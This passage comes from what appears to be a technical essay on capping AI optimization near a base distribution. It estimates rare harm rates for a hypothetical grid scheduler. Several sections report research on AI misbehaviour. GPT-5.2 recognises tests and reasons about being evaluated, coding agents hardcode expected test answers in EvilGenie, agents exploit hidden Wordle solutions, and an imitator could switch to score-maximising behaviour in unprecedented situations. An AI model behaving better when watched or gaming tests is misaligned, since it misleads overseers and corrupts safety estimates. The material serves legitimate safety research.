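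The limit K applies to each response separately. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) proves that models which meet a limit of this kind on every response can still enable verbatim copying. With a fixed series of prompts, a user can extract k bits of the training data per response until they have a whole work. A safe model that guessed those k bits at random would be right with probability 2^−k. A cap of k bits allows the real model a probability up to 2^k times higher, which is just enough for it to be right every time. At 8 bits per response, 1,000 responses could reproduce a 1,000-character text stored at 8 bits per character. Privacy researchers face the same problem when they add up privacy losses over many queries.

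A grid operator could manage the daily budget of 3.32 bits as Anchored Decoding does, using the likelihood-ratio version. Each schedule would add 0.0115 bits to the allowance. If the system copied the base distribution from midnight until 6 p.m., it would have about 2.5 bits saved for the evening peak, enough to pick one schedule by best-of-5. But resetting the budget at midnight is safe only if harm can't build up from one day to the next. Otherwise, a system could cause a blackout in steps over several days, just as Cohen's user assembles a text over many responses.

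## How can the base harm rate be estimated when the harm has never been seen?

So far, we have assumed a base harm rate of one in a billion. A real operator would have to estimate it. The most direct way is to draw many schedules from the base distribution, keep those that pass the formal check, and find out whether any would cause a blackout.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the operator tests n checked schedules and finds them all harmless. If the true harm rate is p and the tests are independent, this result has probability (1 − p)^n. For an upper limit on p, we look for the rate at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

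(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, the test would have found at least one harmful schedule more than 95% of the time.

This is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to estimate a probability from a count. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which allows for errors in both directions and gives about 3.7/n at 95% confidence. An operator who only needs to avoid underestimating the harm rate can use 3/n.

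A million tests without a blackout give an upper limit of three in a million on the harm rate. At that rate, a million unselected schedules would cause three blackouts on average, so the operator can't deploy the system at all. The table shows what larger tests would allow and how long they would take at the real pace of one schedule every five minutes.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the harm rate | Budget (bits) | Years at one per five minutes |
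|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Three in a million | −8.23 | 9.5 |
| 100 million | Three in 100 million | −1.58 | 950 |
| 300 million | One in 100 million | 0 | 2,850 |
| 600 million | One in 200 million | 1 | 5,700 |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 3.32 | 28,500 |
| 30 billion | One in 10 billion | 6.64 | 285,000 |

Putting 3/n into the budget formula and solving for n gives the number of clean tests for any budget:

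n = 3·N·2^b / T

With a tolerance of 1%, the operator needs 300 clean tests for every schedule in the deployment before the system may do any selection. Each further bit of optimization doubles the number of tests needed.

### Why the upper limit belongs in the formula

When a test finds no harm, the harm rate that best fits the result is zero. If the operator put zero into the formula, the budget would be infinite, whether the test had covered ten schedules or ten billion.

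A budget based on a best guess above zero can also be far too generous, because the risk grows in proportion to p0. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 90% chance that p0 is one in a billion and a 10% chance that it is one in 10 million. The best guess is one in a billion, which gives a budget of 3.32 bits. With that budget, the worst-case chance of a blackout is about 1% if the guess is right and about 63% if it is wrong. The overall risk is about 7%, seven times the tolerance, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely case. Using the higher rate gives a budget of −3.32 bits, so the system would stay off.

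The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Overestimating p0 makes the system do its task less well than it safely could, while underestimating it can cause a blackout.

Even a 95% limit may be too lenient for an operator who tolerates only a 1% chance of harm. If the true rate were just above the limit, the tests would still find no harm about one time in 20. For the same number of tests, n, raising the confidence to 99.9% raises the limit from 3/n to 6.9/n, which reduces the optimization budget by about 1.2 bits.

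### The limits of reliability testing

Butler and Finelli (1993) examined this problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear on average.

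That requirement follows from the same multiplication as the grid's budget. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

Testing can take impractically long even when engineers try to save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. The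 remaining bugs are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command-and-control system, the estimated time between failures grew 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

They also warn that a fix can introduce a new bug, which could make the program much worse. A grid operator who finds a harmful schedule has an easier repair, because a new rule in the specification can only remove schedules. If the rule removes 10% of the schedules that used to pass, the harm rate among the rest can rise by at most 11%, a factor of 1/0.9. But the operator still can't treat the test as clean, because one harmful schedule in n raises the 95% limit from 3/n to 4.74/n. The operator needs fresh tests to bring the limit back down.

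Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. The grid scheduler might qualify. If a simulator could test a schedule in a tenth of a second, 3 billion tests would take 9.5 years on one computer, or 3.5 days on 1,000. They caution that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody has to decide whether each answer is right.

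Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, return to the subject and agree that cheap computing has made far larger tests feasible. They argue that the main doubt is then about the simulator and the method used to judge its results. They also deny having set a universal numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence the claim requires.

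### Adding what the operator already believes

The 3/n rule does not use anything the operator knew before the test. Bayesian inference can, but it normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible harm rate, and nobody can justify one in such detail. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst prior consistent with them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) traces the method to Bishop and colleagues, who applied it to safety-critical systems.

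Suppose the assessor is 99% confident, before any testing, that the grid's base harm rate is at most one in 2 billion, and has no opinion about where the rate lies if it is higher. A cap of 3.32 bits makes a million selected schedules about as risky as ten million unselected ones. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, y the rate it refers to, k the number of clean tests and m the ten million schedules. If the doubtful 1% sits at some higher rate x, the chance of at least one blackout after k clean tests is:

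[θ(1 − y)^k·(1 − (1 − y)^m) + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^k·(1 − (1 − x)^m)] / [θ(1 − y)^k + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^k]

The calculation uses the x that maximizes this. Salako and Muhammad (2025) prove in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that, for any number of such partial beliefs, the worst prior puts all its probability on a few isolated rates. They also give equations for finding those rates.

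With no tests, the worst-case risk is about 1.5%, because the assessor's 1% doubt could mean a certain blackout. After ten million clean tests, the worst-case risk falls to 0.75%, which is within the tolerance. The worst case is then a harm rate x of about seven in 100 million. A system with that rate has roughly an even chance of passing all ten million tests and, if it passes, an even chance of causing a blackout during the deployment. The 1% doubt therefore contributes 1% × ½ × ½, or 0.25%, and the rate the assessor was confident about contributes the other 0.5%.

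Direct testing needs 3 billion tests, 300 times as many as the ten million needed here. The difference comes from the assessor's initial 99% confidence, and someone has to defend that figure. At 90% confidence, the operator would need about 75 million clean tests. The assessor must also be confident of a lower rate than the one in a billion that the budget assumes. If the assessor could vouch only for one in a billion, that rate would use up almost the entire tolerance, leaving little room for the chance that the assessor is wrong.

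Salako and Muhammad list evidence that can support such beliefs, including long use of the same software elsewhere and detailed analysis of parts of its code. They also stress that the method is conservative only if its assumptions hold. Small departures from independence between tests can change the result significantly. Grid schedules issued five minutes apart face nearly the same demand and weather, so a million schedules from one mild spring may be worth only a few thousand independent tests. Sometimes the method requires more tests than can practically be run. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions an application to autonomous vehicles that identified circumstances where road testing could not demonstrate the required safety.

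### Estimating rates too low to sample

AI researchers have several ways to estimate the rates of behaviours that ordinary sampling would miss. In an early example, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often prompts from an artificial distribution lead a language model to produce one chosen token. Later methods cover whole responses.

**Extreme-value extrapolation** uses common cases to predict rarer ones. A query that produces a good response when tested can still have a small chance of producing a bad one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance, the *elicitation probability* p, for each query in a test set. It then takes the ten queries with the highest p, converts each p to −ln(−ln p), and plots the results against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. If the tail of the distribution has a common shape called Gumbel, the points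 lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to predict the highest p in a much larger set.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The queries asked Claude models how to make dangerous substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test set, and in all of them they assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

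For the grid, each query would be a situation, such as a windy night with one large station under repair. The estimate can be too high or too low, and an error of a factor of ten is as large as the operator's entire budget. The method also needs at least ten situations in which the probability of harm is measurably above zero. Jones and colleagues could calculate that probability directly in most of their experiments because they had chosen the harmful sentence in advance, but an operator can't do this for a kind of blackout that nobody has described.

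**Importance sampling** draws samples from a system altered to cause the harm more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose an engineer alters the base scheduler until 1% of its schedules cause blackouts. If each of these harmful schedules was 10 million times less likely under the original scheduler, it counts as one ten-millionth of a blackout. In 10,000 draws, about 100 would be harmful, and the estimated rate would be 100 × 10^−7 / 10,000, or one in a billion. Direct sampling would need billions of draws to find the same rate.

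In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made models less likely to refuse harmful requests by adding a vector to their internal activations. They tested five models on 313 harmful queries. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely response, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries, but when sampled 10,000 times per query, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. Importance sampling with the altered model matched these brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

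The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many runs, but a single run can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose nine-tenths of the grid's harm rate comes from low-voltage blackouts, but the altered scheduler almost always produces high-voltage ones. Most runs would then give an estimate ten times too low. The average would be right only because an occasional run would include a low-voltage blackout with an enormous weight. The method also needs access to the model's parameters and a reliable judge of harm.

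Angell and colleagues report some estimates far too low to verify with 10,000 samples. For one question about belittling people, they estimated Phi-4's harm rate at five in a trillion. An ordinary rewording of the question raised the estimate to 0.15%, about 300 million times as high. Even if the first figure is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the rate for one situation is weak evidence of the rate across a deployment.

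**Subset simulation** estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score each response for severity, keep the worst 10%, generate new prompts close to the ones that produced them, and repeat. If three rounds each keep a tenth and 23.3% of the last set crosses the final threshold, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 2.33 in 10,000. They estimated this rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 producing at least 6,000 tokens when given nearly random prompts, using 3,700 evaluations and no access to the model's internals.

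At that pace, a rate of one in a billion would take only about 8,200 evaluations. But errors also multiply across steps, so if the estimate at each of nine steps were 20% too low, the final estimate would be about 7.5 times too low, an error of 2.9 bits. Eshra and colleagues claim that their estimates are accurate only in the range where they could compare them with direct sampling. Changing the distribution of prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Their method also needs a severity score that rises as outcomes get closer to the harm. A grid simulator could score how close each schedule comes to the voltage at which generators disconnect, but that score would not guide the search towards blackouts with other causes.

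**Tree search** is the only one of these methods whose error is guaranteed to be one-sided. It can't overestimate the harm rate, but setting a budget requires a guarantee against underestimating it. A language model writes one token at a time, so its possible responses form a tree in which every branch has a known probability. Nazeri and colleagues search the branches most likely to be harmful and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. Any harmful branches they miss would only add to the total, so it is a lower bound on the true harm rate for that prompt, even if the search was poor.

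In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful response and gave an upper limit of 5.2% on the harm rate. Tree search showed that the rate was at least four in 10 million. The true rate could be anywhere between these limits, a range of about 17 bits.

A lower bound can rule out a budget but can't justify one. If a search proved that at least two in a billion checked schedules were harmful, the grid's budget could be no more than log2(5), or 2.32 bits. If it found no harmful schedules, the operator would learn nothing about the maximum. The search also assumes that a harmful response stays harmful whatever comes next, so it stops at the first sign of harm. But a half-written schedule may be dangerous only until a later line starts another generator, so a grid version would have to judge complete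 schedules.

### Incident records, near misses and expert judgement

If the base distribution faithfully imitates human schedulers, their record can also be used to estimate its harm rate. Suppose 30 comparable grids had each issued a schedule every five minutes for 20 years without a blackout of the relevant kind. Those 63 million schedules would put an upper limit of 4.8 in 100 million on the harm rate. This is much lower than the limit a million simulated tests would give, but still nearly five times too high to allow even a budget of zero bits. Reaching a low enough limit would take about 95 years of records from the 30 grids without such a blackout.

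Records can also mislead. Equipment and rules change, so old schedules may be poor evidence about today's grid. Investigators may disagree about whether a schedule caused a blackout or merely preceded it. A month before the Iberian blackout of 2025, a record of European blackouts from excess voltage would have shown no cases.

Near misses are more common than blackouts, but counting them improves the estimate only if other evidence, such as a physical model of how generators disconnect, shows how often they turn into blackouts. Suppose the 63 million schedules included 63 near misses, or one in a million. If one near miss in 1,000 turned into a blackout, the harm rate would be one in a billion. But the records can't establish the figure of one in 1,000. With 63 near misses and no blackouts, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3/63 on the share of near misses that become blackouts. Multiplying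 this by one in a million gives 4.8 in 100 million, the same limit the operator already had. Counting near misses also leaves out any harm that gives no warning.

Experts can supply the missing probabilities, or the initial confidence for conservative Bayesian inference. The budget can depend on how their opinions are combined. If one expert puts p0 at one in a billion and another at one in 10 million, the ordinary average is about five in 100 million, which gives a budget of −2.3 bits. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is one in 100 million and gives a budget of zero. If the experts are equally likely to be right, the operator should use the ordinary average, because the risk is proportional to p0 and not to its logarithm. The accuracy of this average still depends on the two guesses, and experts rarely get feedback on events this rare.

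### Recognising a harmful output that passed the check

All of these methods need a judge, human or automated, to recognise harm. If the judge notices only a fraction c of harmful schedules, the 95% limit after n apparently clean tests is 3/(c·n). With a judge that notices one in ten, 3 billion apparently clean tests give a limit of one in 100 million, which leaves no bits for selection. If the judge never notices a certain kind of harm, no number of tests can set a limit on it.

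Estimating c is difficult because the operator has no collection of harmful schedules that passed the check. Engineers could plant examples based on past blackouts, but these would only measure how well the judge recognises familiar problems. False alarms are also a problem, because a judge that wrongly flags one schedule in a million would flag 3,000 of the 3 billion, and experts would have to examine each one. If they dismissed a harmful schedule as a false alarm, the operator would wrongly conclude that the test had found none.

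Using an automatic judge is also circular, because if the judge can recognise harmful schedules, the operator could add it to the formal check. The specification gap would then consist of the harms the judge misses. A judge is useful for testing mainly when it can do something the check can't, such as run a detailed physical simulation that takes an hour, which is too slow for a system that issues a schedule every five minutes. But if the simulation and the check use the same world model, both will contain its errors. A simulator that doesn't represent how generators respond to a sudden rise in voltage would pass every schedule that is dangerous because of that response.

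### When a model recognises a test

A measured harm rate can also be too low because the model behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

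Recognising a test biases the estimated rate only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is less exact. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues also found that this reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated deployments. But counting such remarks doesn't measure the bias. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can internally represent that it is being tested without saying so, and that the strength of that representation doesn't necessarily predict how much its outputs change.

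We can still make an upper estimate of the bias. Suppose a model is harmless whenever it thinks it is in a test, and has the same harm rate in all other cases. If it recognises 98.9% of tests and mistakes 5.38% of real use for a test, the measured rate would be about 86 times too low. Correcting for this would take 6.4 bits, almost twice the grid's budget. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero and no correction would be possible. The real bias may be much smaller, but we can't tell how much smaller from the numbers so far, and extra samples wouldn't reduce the bias.

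More realistic tests, which a model is less likely to recognise as tests, can help estimate the rate of a harm that has never been seen. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. On all three measures, the rate at which GPT-5.2 recognised these simulated deployments as tests, or reasoned about being tested, was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. Simulating a coding agent's tools was harder. When the simulator had only basic information, another model choosing between a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had copies of the original code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

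Williams and colleagues' forecasts of misbehaviour were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates they later observed. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, a 21-fold underestimate, or 4.4 bits. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. With about 700,000 samples, the study could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of 0.00286%, nearly 29,000 times the grid's p0. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

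A grid operator could run the base scheduler on live data without carrying out its schedules, which would make the test inputs identical to real ones. This would produce only about 105,000 schedules a year, far too few to measure p0 but enough to compare the rates of common behaviours, such as leaving little voltage margin, with those in the faster simulated tests. If the rates differed by a factor of ten, the operator would have reason to suspect that the simulated estimate of p0 is off by at least as much.

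## When does the calculated budget allow too much or too little?

Estimating p0 from human schedulers' records assumes that the imitation model is as safe as the people it imitates. People may never issue a certain kind of schedule, but a model trained on only some of their schedules has too little evidence to rule that kind out, so it has to give it some probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that an optimizer can find such schedules and make them more likely.

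A simple Bayesian calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model initially treats every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely for how often people issue a certain kind of harmful schedule. After n schedules without one, it gives the next schedule a 1/(n + 2) chance of being that kind. With the 63 million schedules from 30 grids, this probability is about 16 times the p0 in the grid example, and the budget falls from 3.32 bits to −0.66. A model with more information about power systems would give a lower probability, but probably not zero.

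Training doesn't remove the problem, because it mainly penalises the model for giving too little probability to things people do. Suppose people never issue a certain schedule and the model issues it one time in a million. The KL divergence of the people from the model is only about a millionth of a nat. A system that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this form to show that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the system may be arbitrarily far from the people even if both are close to the model.

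The operator can fix part of this by measuring p0 on the model's own schedules, which include its mistakes. The cap then limits harm as calculated, but only in the kinds of situations the tests covered. Suppose one schedule in 100,000 faces an unprecedented situation, and the model's harm rate there is one in 1,000. These schedules alone would add one in 100 million to the average harm rate, using up the whole 1% tolerance before any selection.

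### Situations without precedent

The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper is about such situations. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability.

For any program that predicts what human schedulers do, a second program could make the same predictions until some new event, such as two undersea cables failing on the same night, and then predict whatever actions earn the highest score. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its prior probability is 2^−Δ times that of the first. Training data from before the event can't change this ratio, because both programs make the same predictions about it. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about 2^−Δ to score-maximising behaviour. An optimizer can switch to that behaviour using about Δ bits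 of its budget, even if human schedulers would never behave that way.

Δ is roughly the length of the code needed to describe the event, the score and a search for high-scoring actions. More training data helps very little. It only reduces the number of simple events that have not happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. An optimizer can also imitate people until such an event occurs and save its budget for then, which is easier if the operator lets unused bits carry forward.

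The argument also applies to a likelihood-ratio cap, because the proof bounds the ratio for every sequence of actions. The size of the budget still matters. If Δ were 100 bits, a cap of 3.32 bits on the whole deployment would rule out a complete switch. A cap of 3.32 bits on each schedule could allow the switch if the system could spread it over 31 schedules, because the caps would then add up to more than 100 bits.

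The theorem proves that a possibly dangerous policy can use little of the budget, but not that training would find such a policy. No computer can run the ideal imitator, and the result is alarming only if achieving near-maximal scores is harmful. Pure imitation may be much safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would put humanity at risk of extinction, and explain why they think those arguments are flawed.

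An operator can also leave the base distribution by writing an unusual prompt. Carey notes that a language model given a prompt resembles a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written that prompt. If one scheduling record in a million opens with a request for the lowest cost ever achieved, prompting the model with that opening uses about 20 bits of optimization relative to ordinary schedules. The operator can account for this by measuring p0 with the same prompt.

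### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in the experiment where a language model plays a teacher and learns to say nothing. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's replies and served as the base distribution for the teacher. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and each empty reply earned half the maximum reward.

The teacher used most of its KL budget early in the conversation. Once the transcript contained a few empty replies, the base model gave further empty replies a higher probability, so continuing them used very little KL. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and so increased the reward. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the spacing change, and the teacher only partly succeeded in getting empty replies.

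GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the teacher that had been less free to optimize.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

When the conversation was twice as long but the budget was unchanged, silences were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. This supports limiting the total for a sequence rather than the average per token, because the average halved while the behaviour stayed the same or got worse.

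A budget of 10 nats allows a behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. But they did not measure how often this behaviour occurs in the training data. They also acknowledge that the experiment didn't test their theorem's assumption that near-optimal strategies are simple. Both budgets in the experiment are several times larger than the grid's 3.32 bits (2.30 nats), so it is weak evidence about applying a limit that small to a whole deployment.

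### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose making the imitator pessimistic about what people would do. The imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three explanations put the probability of running a gas plant at 20%, 25% and 30%. The imitator runs it with probability 20% and leaves it off with probability 70%, the lowest of 80%, 75% and 70%. In the remaining 10% of cases, it asks a person.

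If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than people do. A cap or KL limit measured from this imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from people, so the operator could use human records to estimate p0 without worrying about the model's leftover probabilities.

People would have to answer the requests, but these become rarer. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of the probability of asking at each step add up to a finite total, even over infinite time. The theorem allows the probability to fall, for example, as one over the square root of the number of schedules so far, which would mean about 2,000 requests in a million schedules, but it doesn't guarantee that figure. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator in practice. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to endorse this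 where a catastrophe is possible.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm of this kind. It picks one of k models at random and samples an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, the algorithm abstains. Its harm rate is at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

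R works like the factor 2^b, so R = 10 would use the grid's whole budget without making any schedule cheaper. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the method could still abstain up to 35% of the time. In a test, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method returned none of those pictures for 30 prompts, but with so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. Its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may have so little overlap on long outputs that the method would almost always abstain. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a way to identify and exclude unsafe models.

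In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, someone objected that staying close to human behaviour stops working when people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People may recognise a cure for malaria even if some of the steps towards it look nothing like what they would have done. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance. Someone in the discussion also suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the output has to look normal as well as each token. A grid operator could do this with daily totals for each power station, but nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

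### Changing the mix of situations

As with the schedules issued during storms, the base harm rate can vary between situations without affecting the budget, as long as selection doesn't change how often each situation arises. Under the cap, selection multiplies the harm rate in each situation by at most 2^b, so it multiplies the average by at most 2^b too.

If selection changes how common each situation is, the bound fails, as in the example of the line that stays hot. But if the operator can ensure that no situation becomes more than c times as common, the average harm rate is at most c·2^b·p0, and the budget falls by log2(c) bits. For c = 4, the grid's budget would be 1.32 bits, which allows only best-of-2.

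*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found this kind of drift in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The score gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, so the trained system tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Each dose looked normal, but the small differences accumulated until typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that penalties on actions alone can almost never guarantee an improvement in the true goal.

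They compared penalizing unusual actions with penalizing unusual combinations of state and action. The second penalty used the chi-squared divergence, which measures the same thing as the order-2 Rényi divergence on a different scale. The table gives the true reward at the best penalty strength they tried, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Training method | Glucose control (thousands) | Pandemic response |
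|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 |

In these two tasks, penalising unusual actions prevented most of the damage but barely improved on the base policy. It did better in a traffic simulator and a simple grid world, where it beat the base policy but not the best penalty on states. An operator couldn't choose the best penalty strength in the same way, because that requires knowing the true reward.

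Tests of coding agents show how much a change in the mix of problems could matter. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three agents wrote the expected test answers directly into their programs on 0% to 2.1% of 145 clearly stated problems, but on 22% to 44% of nine ambiguous ones. If the rates were 1% and 33%, the average over all 154 problems would be about 3%. An agent that steered itself to only the ambiguous problems could then cheat about 11 times as often, even if its rate on each type of problem stayed the same. Nine ambiguous problems are too few to estimate this ratio confidently.

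A system's own past behaviour is also part of its situation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents that played ten games of Wordle in a row and could exploit a hidden solution. They were much more likely to do so if they had already done it in an earlier game. This is partly because models often needed several games to find the exploit, but the pattern still violates the assumption that the base harm rate is at most p0 whatever came before.

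### Unrecorded gains and losses

The budget can also be too large if the operator calculates it from average net outcomes instead of harm alone. Carey proves that if unrecorded gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

Suppose half of the human schedules keep a fast-responding station running, and selection reduces this to 40%. Each schedule with the station brings an unrecorded gain of €1 million, and each schedule without it brings an unrecorded loss of €1 million. The human schedules average zero, but the selected schedules lose an average of €200,000 each. Selection used only 0.26 bits, and if the gains and losses were a thousand times larger, the average loss would be too, without using more bits.

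The blackout formula avoids this by counting only the probability of harm, but the operator has to define harm broadly enough to include a failure to prevent a blackout. If fast-responding stations protect the grid from faults that no schedule causes, switching them off makes blackouts more likely, but an investigator might still blame only the fault.

Carey's theorems also show that if unrecorded losses have a maximum but gains don't, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or plain imitation, so any intermediate budget is a poor choice. Suppose no schedule can lose more than €5 beyond what its score shows, and the cheapest schedule saves €50 compared with the average one. Always choosing the cheapest then guarantees a net saving of at least €45, and a likelihood-ratio cap that prevented this would lower the guarantee.

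### Where harmful outputs rank

If the budget is too strict for rare blackouts, the most likely reason is that it assumes harmful schedules score highest. How much best-of-n multiplies the harm rate depends on where those schedules actually rank. If u is a schedule's rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, best-of-n multiplies that schedule's probability by about n·u^(n−1). The average of this factor over the harmful schedules is the multiplier for the harm rate.

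| Ranks of the harmful schedules | Best-of-10 | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All at the very top | 10 | 1,000 |
| One in ten at the very top, the rest spread evenly | 1.9 | 101 |
| Spread evenly over the top tenth | 6.5 | 10 |
| Spread evenly over the top half | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spread evenly over all ranks | 1 | 1 |
| All at the middle | 0.02 | Almost 0 |

If score and harm are unrelated, the budget forbids selection that would not increase the harm rate. The budget is also too strict if harmful schedules are spread evenly over the top tenth of scores, since the harm rate then never rises more than tenfold, which the operator can accept. But the second row is a reason to be careful about relaxing the limit. In that case, a best-of-10 test would show the harm rate less than doubling, and an operator who relied on it to justify best-of-1,000 would get a 101-fold increase.

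The shape of this relationship also affects whether a quantilizer is useful. If harm starts only near the top of the ranking, a moderate q can give good schedules with little harm. The schedules will be mostly mediocre if q is too large and mostly harmful if it is too small. If every high-scoring schedule is harmful, no q works because the score itself is faulty.

These failures matter more for common harms than for rare ones. If p0 is one in a billion, at most one in 100 million of the schedules in the top tenth can be harmful. But if 5% of base schedules put off important maintenance, and those schedules are the cheapest, they make up half of the top tenth.

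An alternative design picks at random from all outputs whose score is within a few percent of the best. This avoids mediocre outputs but removes the limit on bits. If only one schedule in a billion scores that well, picking one of them from all schedules takes about 30 bits. It is safer to cap the score at a level that many ordinary schedules can reach, so that exceeding it earns no extra reward.

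A more cautious score can also lower the multiplier. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary scoring model with one trained to be pessimistic. With the ordinary score, a language model did much better when a KL penalty kept it close to its base distribution. With the pessimistic score, it did better without the penalty, even though it moved far from the base. Distance from the base distribution is therefore a poor measure of actual harm when the score is reliable. For the grid, though, someone would have to know that the score was pessimistic about harms nobody had listed.

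### Carey's experiments

In the three simulated tasks, Carey used five random seeds to compare plain imitation and full optimization with quantilizers at q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, which correspond to between 1 and 6.64 bits of optimization. The quantilizers beat the full optimizer in every task, but clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot at q = 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference there.

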